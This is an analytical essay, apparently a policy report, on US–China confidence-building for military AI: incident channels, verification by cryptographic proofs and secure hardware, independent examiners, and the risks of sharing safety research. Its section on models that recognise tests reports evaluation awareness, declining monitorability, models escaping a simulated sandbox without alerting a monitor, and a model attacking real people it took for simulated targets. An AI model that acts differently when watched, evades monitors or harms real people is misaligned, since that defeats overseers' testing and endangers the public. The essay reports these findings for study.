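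The incident channel would be used after a failure. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models, but EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would qualify. The channel might cover a chat model that helps hackers but not an army drone that strays across a border.

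In the Tsinghua essays, Qi would limit such a channel to finding out whether an anomaly is real, whether it is spreading and whether somebody has faked it, and leave blame for later. Each side would fill in a short template covering the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident it is about the cause, any signs of deception and what it has done to contain the problem. Kahl adds that AI can now imitate an official's voice or messages, a problem the designers of the 1963 hotline did not face. He suggests agreed methods for checking that a communication is genuine.

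A channel can deliver an explanation quickly without making it believable. Suppose an American drone boat rams a Chinese patrol vessel and Washington reports a software fault within ten minutes. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the report, and the role-play DefenseScoop described suggests it would do so only if Washington had been open about safety before the accident.

### Why each side holds back

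American officials have long complained that the PLA discloses too little about its forces, and they doubt that talks with it will last. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The dialogues resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, China suspended talks on arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. China could likewise stop using an incident channel during a crisis over Taiwan, when the two countries would need it. Testing information is less vulnerable, because a document that a government has already published or handed over remains available after talks stop.

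Kahl gives a more technical reason in his comment on Sisson's paper. Much AI software has both civilian and military uses, and an observer cannot easily tell a drone that carries an AI model from one that does not. Confirming that a rival was keeping an agreement might therefore require such close inspection that the rival feared espionage or had its weaknesses exposed. This is a strong objection to inspections but a much weaker one to exchanging general procedures, which Kahl recommends.

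Competition also makes Washington reluctant. Trump said at the September summit that he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Bessent has said that the United States can hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead". After Shenzhen, he called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but insisted that the rivalry would not affect the promise on military use. Some Chinese commentators instead believed that Washington wanted a dialogue because it feared that China was gaining the advantage, Asia Times (2026) reported.

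Chinese writers worry about exposing weakness. In the Tsinghua essays, Sun writes that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term. Qi adds that neither country wants to look weak in military AI, and that a weaker nuclear power has more to fear from AI because better reconnaissance might let the stronger side find and destroy the forces the weaker side needs to retaliate. China's nuclear arsenal is much smaller than America's, so Beijing has particular reason to guard information about how its strategic systems perform. Its reasons for hiding general test procedures are less obvious. Embarrassment may be one, since some of the Chinese specialists Bresnick studied thought the PLA's testing practices were too weak.

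The other main Chinese complaint is about American technology controls. In her comment on Sisson's paper, Xiao lists tighter export controls, investment screening and the blacklisting of Chinese firms, and writes that China sees these measures as an attempt to contain its AI development. AsiaOne reported that on the Monday before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. American officials can argue that they are keeping powerful hardware from a rival military, but Chinese officials will find it harder to justify sharing information with Washington in the week of a new restriction.

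Another obstacle is that an exchange of general procedures would require China to disclose more new information than the United States, which has already published its directive on autonomous weapons and its test guidebook. American officials could make the exchange more even by adding something unpublished but fairly harmless, such as pooled test results. Xiao's advice to start with less sensitive subjects, including AI safety principles and best practices, would postpone this problem along with any discussion of how either military tests its weapons.

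## Can a claim about testing be checked without exposing the system?

A rival has little reason to believe an unchecked claim about testing AI, but an army has good reason to keep inspectors away from its models. American and Russian officials faced a similar problem with plutonium in the 1990s. Both governments were removing it from their weapons programmes and considered letting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirm this. But an inspector who measured a warhead component thoroughly could learn how to design one.

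### Checking plutonium without seeing the measurements

They worked on a solution called an information barrier, a sealed computer that sits between a measuring instrument and the inspector. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* describes a simple barrier as taking data from the instrument and processing them. Suppose the inspector wants to know whether a closed container holds plutonium from a weapon. Detectors pick up the radiation, the computer compares the readings with agreed thresholds, and a green or red light shows the inspector the result without revealing the readings.

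The United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to develop such a system, according to the IAEA (2001). Behind the barrier, the system was to check whether plutonium was present, its mass, and its mix of isotopes (weapon-grade plutonium is at least 93 per cent plutonium-239), according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) records 98 joint events over six years, and the working group also drafted a model legal agreement. But neither government ever committed itself to using the system, and Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) noted the lack of any legal commitment. The project ended in 2002, after politics had changed in both countries. Scientists kept working on the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

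Britain and Norway began developing a simpler and cheaper barrier in 2007. Hoibraten (2011) calls their project the first in which a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one worked together on verifying warhead dismantlement. They started with the task they considered easiest, following a single warhead, and rehearsed an inspection in Norway in June 2009 with an imaginary one. Their barrier tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. Mykkeltveit (2012) explains that inspectors would use it on sealed containers. They would also need other techniques to track each item throughout the process, because a green light shows what is in the container but not where it came from.

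The hardest question was who should build the box. The inspector may suspect that a box built by the host always shows a green light, while the host may suspect that one built by the inspector secretly stores the readings. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research*, which covers 2010 to 2015, still describes the project's focus as building technology that both parties can trust. The US Department of Energy (2017) concluded from joint work with Britain that a monitoring regime depends on balancing the protection of information against giving inspectors enough of it.

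Checking a claim without exposing the system is in some ways easier for AI than for nuclear warheads, and in some ways harder. The barrier that protects secret information can be mathematical rather than physical. But a model's error rate depends on which images it is given, whereas plutonium has the same isotopes in the test room as in the warhead. A model is also a file that its owner can copy or replace in seconds.

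### Fingerprints of the model and the test plan

The easiest method uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. If a developer changes one of the drone model's hundreds of millions of numbers, the whole fingerprint changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint, or to reconstruct the model from the fingerprint.

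Before the trials start, an army would compute one fingerprint for the model and another for the test plan, and publish both. After the trials, it would show the files to an examiner it trusts, who would recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the published ones. If they match, the army has not swapped the model or rewritten the plan to suit the results. The army should add a long random number to the plan before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise, a rival who suspected that the plan was "299 flights, a third at dusk" could try likely wordings until one produced the published fingerprint.

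Fingerprints could also stop an army from repeating a test series until the drone passes, but only if the army has to enter every series in a numbered public log and report the outcome of each. Otherwise, it could publish 14 fingerprints and later mention only the series that the drone passed. The log would have a small military drawback, since a rival could use it to see how often the army updates its model. A more serious limitation is that a fingerprint doesn't show whether the trials took place or how they went, so somebody still has to see the files and the results.

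### Proving the score of a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement would be "the model with this fingerprint got this score on this test".

This kind of proof works because running a model is a long series of additions, multiplications and a few other operations. The prover turns these into polynomial equations that hold only if every step was correct, and the verifier checks the equations at random points. In simplified form, two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a verifier who picks one of *N* points at random has at most a *d*/*N* chance of missing a false result. With a degree of one million and about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, that chance is less than one in 10⁷⁰. Further cryptography hides the model's own numbers during the check.

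*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models. The auditor first decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable. The developer then commits to the model by publishing something like a fingerprint of it, which also allows the developer to prove facts about the model later. The auditor chooses the test questions only after this, so the developer can't train the model on them. The developer runs the model and sends back the score with a proof, which the auditor can check without seeing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Checking took less than half a second. These timings cover only the main operations, so a real audit would take longer.

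Such proofs were far slower until recently. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, *ZKTorch* (2025) cut the time from about an hour to ten minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a model with seven billion weights, using a specialised system called zkLLM. The same paper offers a method that takes milliseconds, but it relies on weaker assumptions and includes some of the model's weights in the proof, which an army would be unlikely to accept.

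*DiFR* (2025) judges such proofs impractical for everyday use, citing an estimate that zkLLM would take about 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-weight model. That estimate looks much too high because it assumes a separate 803-second proof for every token. One proof of that length can cover 2,048 tokens, and checking a finished text requires only one pass through the model. *Sable* (November 2026) spreads the proving time over the whole text in this way. Its proofs for a 32-billion-weight model take 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight per token, or roughly 15 to 25 seconds for 1,000 tokens. They do not yet hide the weights, but *Sable* reports that another new system, FlashProve, does so at a similar speed.

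The largest model in this group has 70 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves time by proving only a random sample of the model's layers, but it reports only one run at that size. Sampling can also miss cheating. If each check covers a tenth of the layers, it has a nine in ten chance of missing cheating confined to one layer, and the verifier needs 44 independent checks for a 99 per cent chance of catching it.

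For the reconnaissance drone, the method is already practical. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports a proving time of 2.2 seconds per picture for VGG-16, an image-recognition model, so proving the results on a test set of 10,000 pictures would take about six hours. The drone's model would probably be larger and use more detailed pictures, but even if proving took ten times as long, it would finish in under three days on one machine.

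The protocol of Liang and colleagues requires the auditor to know the model's architecture, meaning its structure without the learned numbers, which an army may prefer to keep secret. It also proves the score of a simplified copy of the model, with its weights rounded to whole numbers. The army would have to deploy that same copy, or the proof would apply to a slightly different model.

### Running the test on protected hardware

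The third method replaces most of the mathematics with a processor that provides a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed-off part of the computer with encrypted memory, so even the computer's owner cannot see or alter what happens inside. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used one to test a model without showing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the developer.

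The sealed area starts up with software that both sides have inspected. The chip measures this software and signs the measurement with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in, so both sides can confirm what is running. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor the encrypted test. The software runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that links the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test. Anyone can look up the statement in a public log.

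Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with eight billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three tests. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of 12 cents. An evaluator who wanted 30,000 answers of 100 tokens each would pay about $174, a trivial sum for a defence ministry, and wait 19 days. Using several machines would shorten the wait. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with the same protection would reduce the overhead to a factor of about five.

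A bigger problem was that the model had to be compressed to fit. The compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full version, which could also process longer texts. If an army tested a compressed model but deployed the full one, its published score would not measure the performance of the system it used.

Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer, because whoever holds the signing key can sign a false result. American companies (Amazon, Intel, AMD and Nvidia) make the newer products that Schnabl and colleagues discuss, so Chinese officials would wonder whether Washington could obtain a key. Researchers have also broken into several such systems, for example by inferring secrets from side effects of the computation. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on chips from different manufacturers, so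 that each party can rely on the one it trusts, but they admit that one broken chip is then enough to leak the model. The American army would also have to load its model into a Chinese chip before Beijing believed the result. This is the old dispute over who builds the box, and zero-knowledge proofs avoid it because the army can run the proof on its own computers.

A signed record would also be useful after an accident. Schnabl and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose operator proves in court that the model driving it had passed an audit. A state whose drone strayed across a border could similarly prove to its neighbour that the drone's model had passed an audit, which would be better evidence than a message blaming a software fault.

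### An examiner with wide access

States could also rely on a trusted examiner who sees nearly everything and publishes conclusions without revealing the secrets. The clearest recent example is civilian. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, started working inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in October 2026.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company made the arrangement because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious users or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace. Under the terms reported by the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з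 доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand that METR remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

These terms are better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, though it removed nothing.

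The first results of the deeper access showed outsiders that the examiner and the company disagreed, and on what, but did not let them fully judge who was right. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, not only the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the removal, and listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, disagrees with the company. It accepts that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's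 early-warning threshold.

Rival armies would have difficulty finding an examiner both would accept. No defence ministry would give a rival's citizens laptops and free access to its test centre, and an examiner who sees a weakness cannot forget it. Marijan thinks it unlikely that outsiders will ever audit military AI thoroughly. Specialists from a neutral country might be acceptable for less secret systems. The IAEA is a precedent for neutral inspectors, but in the Trilateral Initiative even they were to work behind an information barrier. A domestic auditor such as GAO is more realistic. A foreign government would trust it less than a neutral expert but more than the army itself, particularly when its reports embarrass the Pentagon.

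### A protocol for two rivals

Suppose State A wants to assure State B that its reconnaissance drone rarely mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. They agree to test the claim that the drone makes this mistake with fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000. To support that claim with 95 per cent confidence, the drone's model must label 2,995 randomly chosen pictures of civilian vehicles without once making the mistake. The two states could check this as follows.

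1. B collects 50,000 pictures of civilian vehicles in kinds of scenes that both have agreed on. It publishes a fingerprint of the collection but not the pictures.
2. A commits to its model in a numbered public log. The commitment includes the confidence level at which the drone calls a vehicle military.
3. Each side chooses a secret random number and publishes its fingerprint. Then both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which 2,995 pictures they use. Neither can steer the draw, because each had to fix its number before seeing the other's.
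4. B hands over those pictures. A checks that B has labelled them correctly and runs the model on them.
5. A sends a zero-knowledge proof that the model made no such error. B checks it.

At 2.2 seconds per picture, the proof would take A less than two hours. If all goes well, B learns that one named system passed, which concerns the most sensitive disclosure level, but does not learn what the drone misses.

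Without the agreed scenes and the fixed pass mark, B could use the test to spy. It could choose pictures of rocket launchers under netting and ask whether the drone finds at least half of them, then at least a quarter, and so on. Each answer would halve the range of possible scores, so seven answers would determine the score to within one percentage point. A should therefore limit both the subjects of the pictures and the number of tests.

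The commitment should include the confidence level because A could otherwise change the drone's behaviour without changing the model. With a high confidence level, the drone would mislabel few cars and pass the test. In wartime, A might lower the level so that the drone found more launchers. The drone would then mislabel more cars too, but the model's fingerprint would be the same.

A could also put a different model in its drones, so B would have to inspect some of them. If A had 1,000 drones and a tenth carried another model, B would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one by checking 29 at random. But each drone would need a trustworthy chip to report which model it was running, so B would again have to trust hardware. A could also load a new model by radio as soon as the inspectors left. Even an honest army would keep updating its models. It could produce a proof for each update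 in hours, but inspecting the drones again would take much longer. An examiner stationed at A's software depot would be more likely to notice a swap than a visiting inspector would.

The proof also does not cover conditions missing from the pictures. B's collection would probably show civilian roads in peacetime, because A would not let B photograph the vehicles and terrain it expects to fight over. Cryptography makes the score on this test certain without reducing the doubt about whether the test resembles war. The score also covers only the model, which is the first stage of testing, and not its camera, radio or operator. A perfect proof about Patriot's classification software would not have covered the faulty transponder on the Tornado or the crew's poor view of the airspace.

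A would also choose which systems to submit. CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* favours shared international tests for military AI but names verification as a key issue, because states may conceal systems that perform badly or stay away to avoid revealing what they have. B could ask for a rule requiring A to submit, for example, every type of drone it parades or exports. That would leave out the systems B worries about most, such as those for early warning, because states do not parade or export them.

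Despite these gaps, the protocol would still have some value. An army without a serious test programme could not be confident of passing, and one that cheated would have to maintain two models and hide one of them from its own auditors and allies. But A would have to reveal its architecture and B would have to supply thousands of pictures, and this would give assurance about only one stage of testing in one type of drone. Publishing the fingerprints of test plans would be a more realistic start, because it needs neither new technology nor the rival's help.

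### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a system behaves in a test as it does in use. Volkswagen deliberately broke that assumption by programming diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, as American regulators revealed in 2015. Language models can now recognise tests without being programmed to, a property called evaluation awareness. A language model that summarises intelligence or plans operations can do this, unlike the drone's vision model.

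On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that in 96 per cent of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon noted in its written reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

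A model can consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure from Anthropic that comes closer to showing a change in behaviour. In 43 per cent of the company's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators who looked at the model's internal workings linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. For three earlier models, the share was between 32 and 36 per cent. As cheema complains, Anthropic published little about whether these choices made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

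The effect could be large. A model might make a dangerous error in 5 per cent of real tasks but never in a task it classifies as a test. If it classified 96 per cent of test runs that way, testers would see errors in 0.2 per cent of runs, one twenty-fifth of the real rate. These error rates are invented, and nobody has shown that any model behaves this way. But in such a case, a zero-knowledge proof or a signed result would certify the 0.2 per cent without any sign of a problem, because the model did get that score.

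Testers can look for the difference by reading what a model writes while it works, but AISI found that this is becoming less informative. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. AISI reports in the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than it expected.

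In another AISI test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched what the models did but not what they wrote. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The tested version had its safeguards switched off but still refused in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

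Models also mistake real targets for simulated ones. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

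This could be a particular problem for armies, which hold exercises far more often than they fight wars. A planning model that has been given hundreds of invented crises might classify a real one as another exercise. Testers can make tests harder to distinguish from real use by using more realistic material, and UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which people use a model. For a military model, the most realistic material would be genuine messages from a headquarters. An army's own testers could use them, but no army would give them to a rival that wanted to set the test.

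## Can rivals share AI safety research without improving each other's weapons?

Armies that would never let a rival set their tests might still let civilian scientists from both countries work together on AI safety. Horowitz and Scharre proposed this alongside openness about testing, but they warn in their CNAS paper that joint research that helps a rival make its AI safer may also help it field more effective military AI. For example, a drone that mistakes fewer buses for rocket launchers is safer for bus passengers and also more useful to the army that flies it. Horowitz and Scharre see the same problem in common testing standards, and even in disclosing test procedures, since a rival that learns to test well will end up with better weapons.

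They did not resolve the dilemma. They wrote that a state would have to weigh the danger of a rival having better AI against the danger of it having unsafe AI. "Carefully scoping" the joint research might limit the harm, but they did not say which subjects it should cover.

### When a reliable rival is the safer one

Whether rivals can share AI safety research without improving each other's weapons depends largely on the kind of error the research reduces. An AI system can raise a false alarm, treating something harmless as a threat or a target, or it can miss something real. A country at peace wants its rival's systems to raise fewer false alarms. It has less reason to want them to miss less, because in a war they would be looking for its own forces.

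The two countries' interests are closest in early warning. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missile launches, and the duty officer rightly judged the alarm false. If he and his superiors had believed it, Americans might have died because of a fault in a Soviet sensor. Only a state planning a surprise attack gains from gaps in its rival's early warning. A state that wants to deter war may even prefer its rival to have reliable early warning, because leaders who fear missing an attack have more reason to launch on a doubtful alarm.

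Nuclear command support is a harder case. This software sorts intelligence or drafts options for leaders deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. An error could be just as disastrous, so a state should want its rival's software to work. But better software may also lead the rival to rely on it more, or even to stop checking it. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated system, Perimeter, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge a logic in this, since leaders who are sure of retaliation feel less pressure to launch on ambiguous warning. But automation also leaves fewer people who could notice a mistake.

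It is harder to decide whether to share research on autonomous patrol boats in disputed waters. Suppose a rival's boats have a 4 per cent chance each year of causing a clash by mistake, and one clash in 20 leads to war. The two countries also have a 1 per cent chance each year of going to war for other reasons. If shared research halves the chance of a clash, the yearly chance of war falls from about 1.2 to 1.1 per cent. But the research also makes the rival's boats work better, so any war will be worse for the state that shared it. Sharing is still worthwhile unless the better boats raise that state's losses in a war by more than 1.2/1.1 − 1, or about 9 per cent. If the chance of war for other reasons is 10 per cent instead, the limit drops to about 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but in general, the more likely a deliberate war is, the less a state should help its rival avoid accidents.

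Reliability alone would not make such boats safe. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a human captain can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous boat follows its programming even when the rules no longer make sense. It may also be out of radio contact when its government wants to call it back. Agreed rules for encounters would help with these problems, while research on reliability would help with boats that break their rules. Reliability also makes a rival's actions easier to interpret. If its boats rarely malfunction, a shot from one of them is probably deliberate, and its government will find it harder to pass off an attack as an accident.

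A state has most to lose by improving its rival's battlefield targeting. For example, a rival's drone model might find 64 per cent of rocket launchers and mislabel 5 per cent of civilian lorries as launchers. If shared research helps the model tell them apart, the rival can either cut the share of mislabelled lorries to about 1.6 per cent while finding as many launchers as before, or keep that share at 5 per cent and find 80 per cent of the launchers. (Both results assume that the model's scores for lorries and for launchers follow bell curves of equal width.) The state that shared the research wants its rival to choose fewer mistakes but cannot control the choice, and in wartime the rival will be tempted to find more launchers. Civilians near the front and neutral neighbours therefore have more reason to welcome the research than the opposing army does.

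Safety research can be used for purposes its scientists didn't intend. A method that helps one satellite distinguish a missile launch from reflected sunlight may help another find mobile missile launchers, which a weaker nuclear power fears.

### Locks for Soviet weapons and a docking in orbit

American officials faced a version of this problem in the early 1960s with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the right code from detonating a nuclear weapon. They initially wanted the locks for American weapons in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, they worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a mentally disturbed person might try to fire one. President Kennedy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans to install the locks were under way.

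The United States also shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this was possible. Both countries clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. An early lock was essentially a coded switch in the circuit that armed the bomb, so a Soviet engineer could use the idea in a Soviet warhead without learning anything about an American one. The United States did not share its codes or the workings of its warheads.

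Later locks were harder to share because engineers built them deep into the warhead so that tampering would disable it. Fully explaining such a lock would mean explaining much of the weapon. The Clinton administration declined to give the technology to China in the early 1990s, and the Bush administration declined to give it to Pakistan after September 2001, both partly for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden off switch.

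Kennedy's decision shows how a safety device can add to military strength, even though a lock makes a warhead no more accurate or powerful. Once officials had a way to secure the weapons, they could send more of them to Europe. Bucknall and colleagues note a similar danger with AI, since making a system safer may also make it more suitable for deployment. If research halves the error rate of a rival's patrol boats and the rival then builds four times as many, its neighbours will see twice as many errors.

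The closest AI equivalents of an early lock are simple safeguards outside the model. An early-warning centre could require two different kinds of sensor to agree before its software raises an alert, and a patrol boat could turn for home when it loses its radio link. An engineer can explain either idea in a paragraph without describing any model. Most technical safety research resembles the later locks more closely, because it changes the model itself.

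Horowitz and Scharre's own analogy is the Apollo–Soyuz mission of July 1975, in which an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit and their crews visited each other. The engineers had to agree on a docking mechanism and build a connecting module that worked as an airlock, because the two cabins held different air at different pressures. Apart from that, each country flew its own spacecraft on its own rocket. The docking equipment was a joint project that neither country could complete alone, whereas the lock designs passed from the country that was ahead to the one that was behind.

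The Apollo–Soyuz analogy supports cooperation on whatever lies between two countries' AI systems, such as a common form for reporting incidents, more strongly than it supports joint research on the systems themselves. The mission also took place during a thaw in relations, and no American spacecraft docked with a Russian one again for 20 years.

### Which subjects help a rival most

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that joint safety research could go wrong in four ways. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They consider these risks in four areas and judge that rivals can work together more easily on verification tools and agreed protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluation methods. They do not rank robustness, interpretability or vocabulary separately, so the table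 below extends their reasoning to those subjects.

| Subject | Help to a rival's capability | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Almost none | Long arguments over words |
| Incident reporting | Very little | A detailed report exposes a weakness |
| Verification tools | Little | Inspectors learn about hardware; a partner hides a back door |
| Evaluation methods | Some | Testers pass on ways to get more out of a model |
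| Interpretability | Some, and hard to predict | Finding a fault shows the rival how to fix it |
| Robustness | A great deal | The rival's weapons become harder to fool |

Agreed protocols, which include definitions and rules for reporting incidents, are well suited to cooperation between rivals because they write down what every party already knows. For example, governments can agree on which incidents to report without giving each other access to any system. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states use standard-setting to promote their own interests, and they give Chinese examples, though they consider such misuse the exception. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, was also open about promoting national interests, saying in a statement on its work with other countries' institutes that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

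Verification tools are relatively safe for rivals to share because they usually confirm a claim about a system without improving it. In a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods. Western and Chinese academics at a Track 2 meeting in Venice singled out AI verification as a subject for cooperation. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that mathematical methods for proving that a model meets its specification may reveal properties its developers did not know about, and that a partner could hide a flaw in a shared tool and later use it to cheat. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders who find faults.

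Evaluation is more sensitive because it involves elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. A tester who wants to know whether a model can help a hacker must try hard to make it succeed, and a hacker can then use the same methods. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which developers later built into some of their products. A good test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone seeking that skill measure their progress.

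Robustness research teaches models to cope with altered or hostile inputs. Netting over a launcher works against a drone whose model isn't robust, so a country that helped its rival solve this problem would make its own camouflage less useful. Interpretability research examines a model's inner workings to find out why it gives the answers it does. It might reveal that a rival's tank detector has learned to rely on green fields, and the rival would then retrain it. It might also show an officer that an early-warning alert depends on a single odd patch of cloud. The same tool can improve a weapon or help expose a false alarm, and its inventors cannot control which use a foreign army makes of it.

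Not everyone accepts that safety and capability are so entangled. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) published the proceedings of a workshop on confidence-building measures for foundation models, which are models trained on vast amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. OpenAI held the workshop with a research laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models and their risks, labels for AI-generated content, joint attempts to break models, tabletop exercises, and sharing of datasets and evaluations. The proceedings describe performance and safety as separate streams of research, so states could cooperate on safety while holding back their work on performance. According to the proceedings, this separation is why companies are often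 willing to publish their evaluation tools.

The proceedings distinguish safety from capability using the example of a model that knows nuclear physics (a capability) but refuses to explain how to build a bomb (a safety measure). The separation is convincing there, since teaching a model to refuse does not teach it physics. It is much less convincing for a weapon such as a targeting drone, whose safety consists largely of recognising things correctly, which also makes it effective. Safety and capability overlap even in chat models. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a method that improves safety and performance together.

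The ranking is limited because it covers the risks of sharing and leaves the benefits for others to study. A glossary is safe to share partly because it won't make a drone fly better, but it also won't make one hit fewer civilian vehicles. In general, the subjects that most improve a weapon's reliability also most improve its effectiveness. Incident reporting and verification are partial exceptions because they can help by changing what a rival believes, without improving its weapons.

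Refusing to cooperate would not keep most of this knowledge from a rival, since researchers publish so much of it. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published deep residual networks, a design that greatly improved image recognition and that any army could use. Direct cooperation mostly adds what published papers leave out, such as failed attempts, working code and practical know-how. Because so much is already public, cooperating is both less dangerous and less useful than it would otherwise be.

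### What joint testing has produced

Governments have cooperated most on evaluation, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder, but this cooperation has been among friendly governments. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. China is not a member. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, published by the civil society project CADE, reports that the members confirmed a new name and mandate after a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which no longer includes the word "safety".

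The first exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes examined whether two competent testers get the same score for the same model, a question that any exchange of test results would raise. American, British and Singaporean testers all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that Meta had released for anyone to download. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results for two of the tests.

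| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, per cent correct | 89.9, then 96.2 after correction | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Each team gave the model the same mathematics problems after showing it eight worked examples, but their scores initially differed by up to 6.5 percentage points. The teams shared their code and records, read through the model's answers together and found the cause in their own software, which had limited the length of answers and extracted the final number from them in different ways. After the correction, the model's error rate in Singapore's results fell from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent, although the model itself had not changed. If two rivals had exchanged only their original scores, one might have accused the other of dishonesty because of a software bug.

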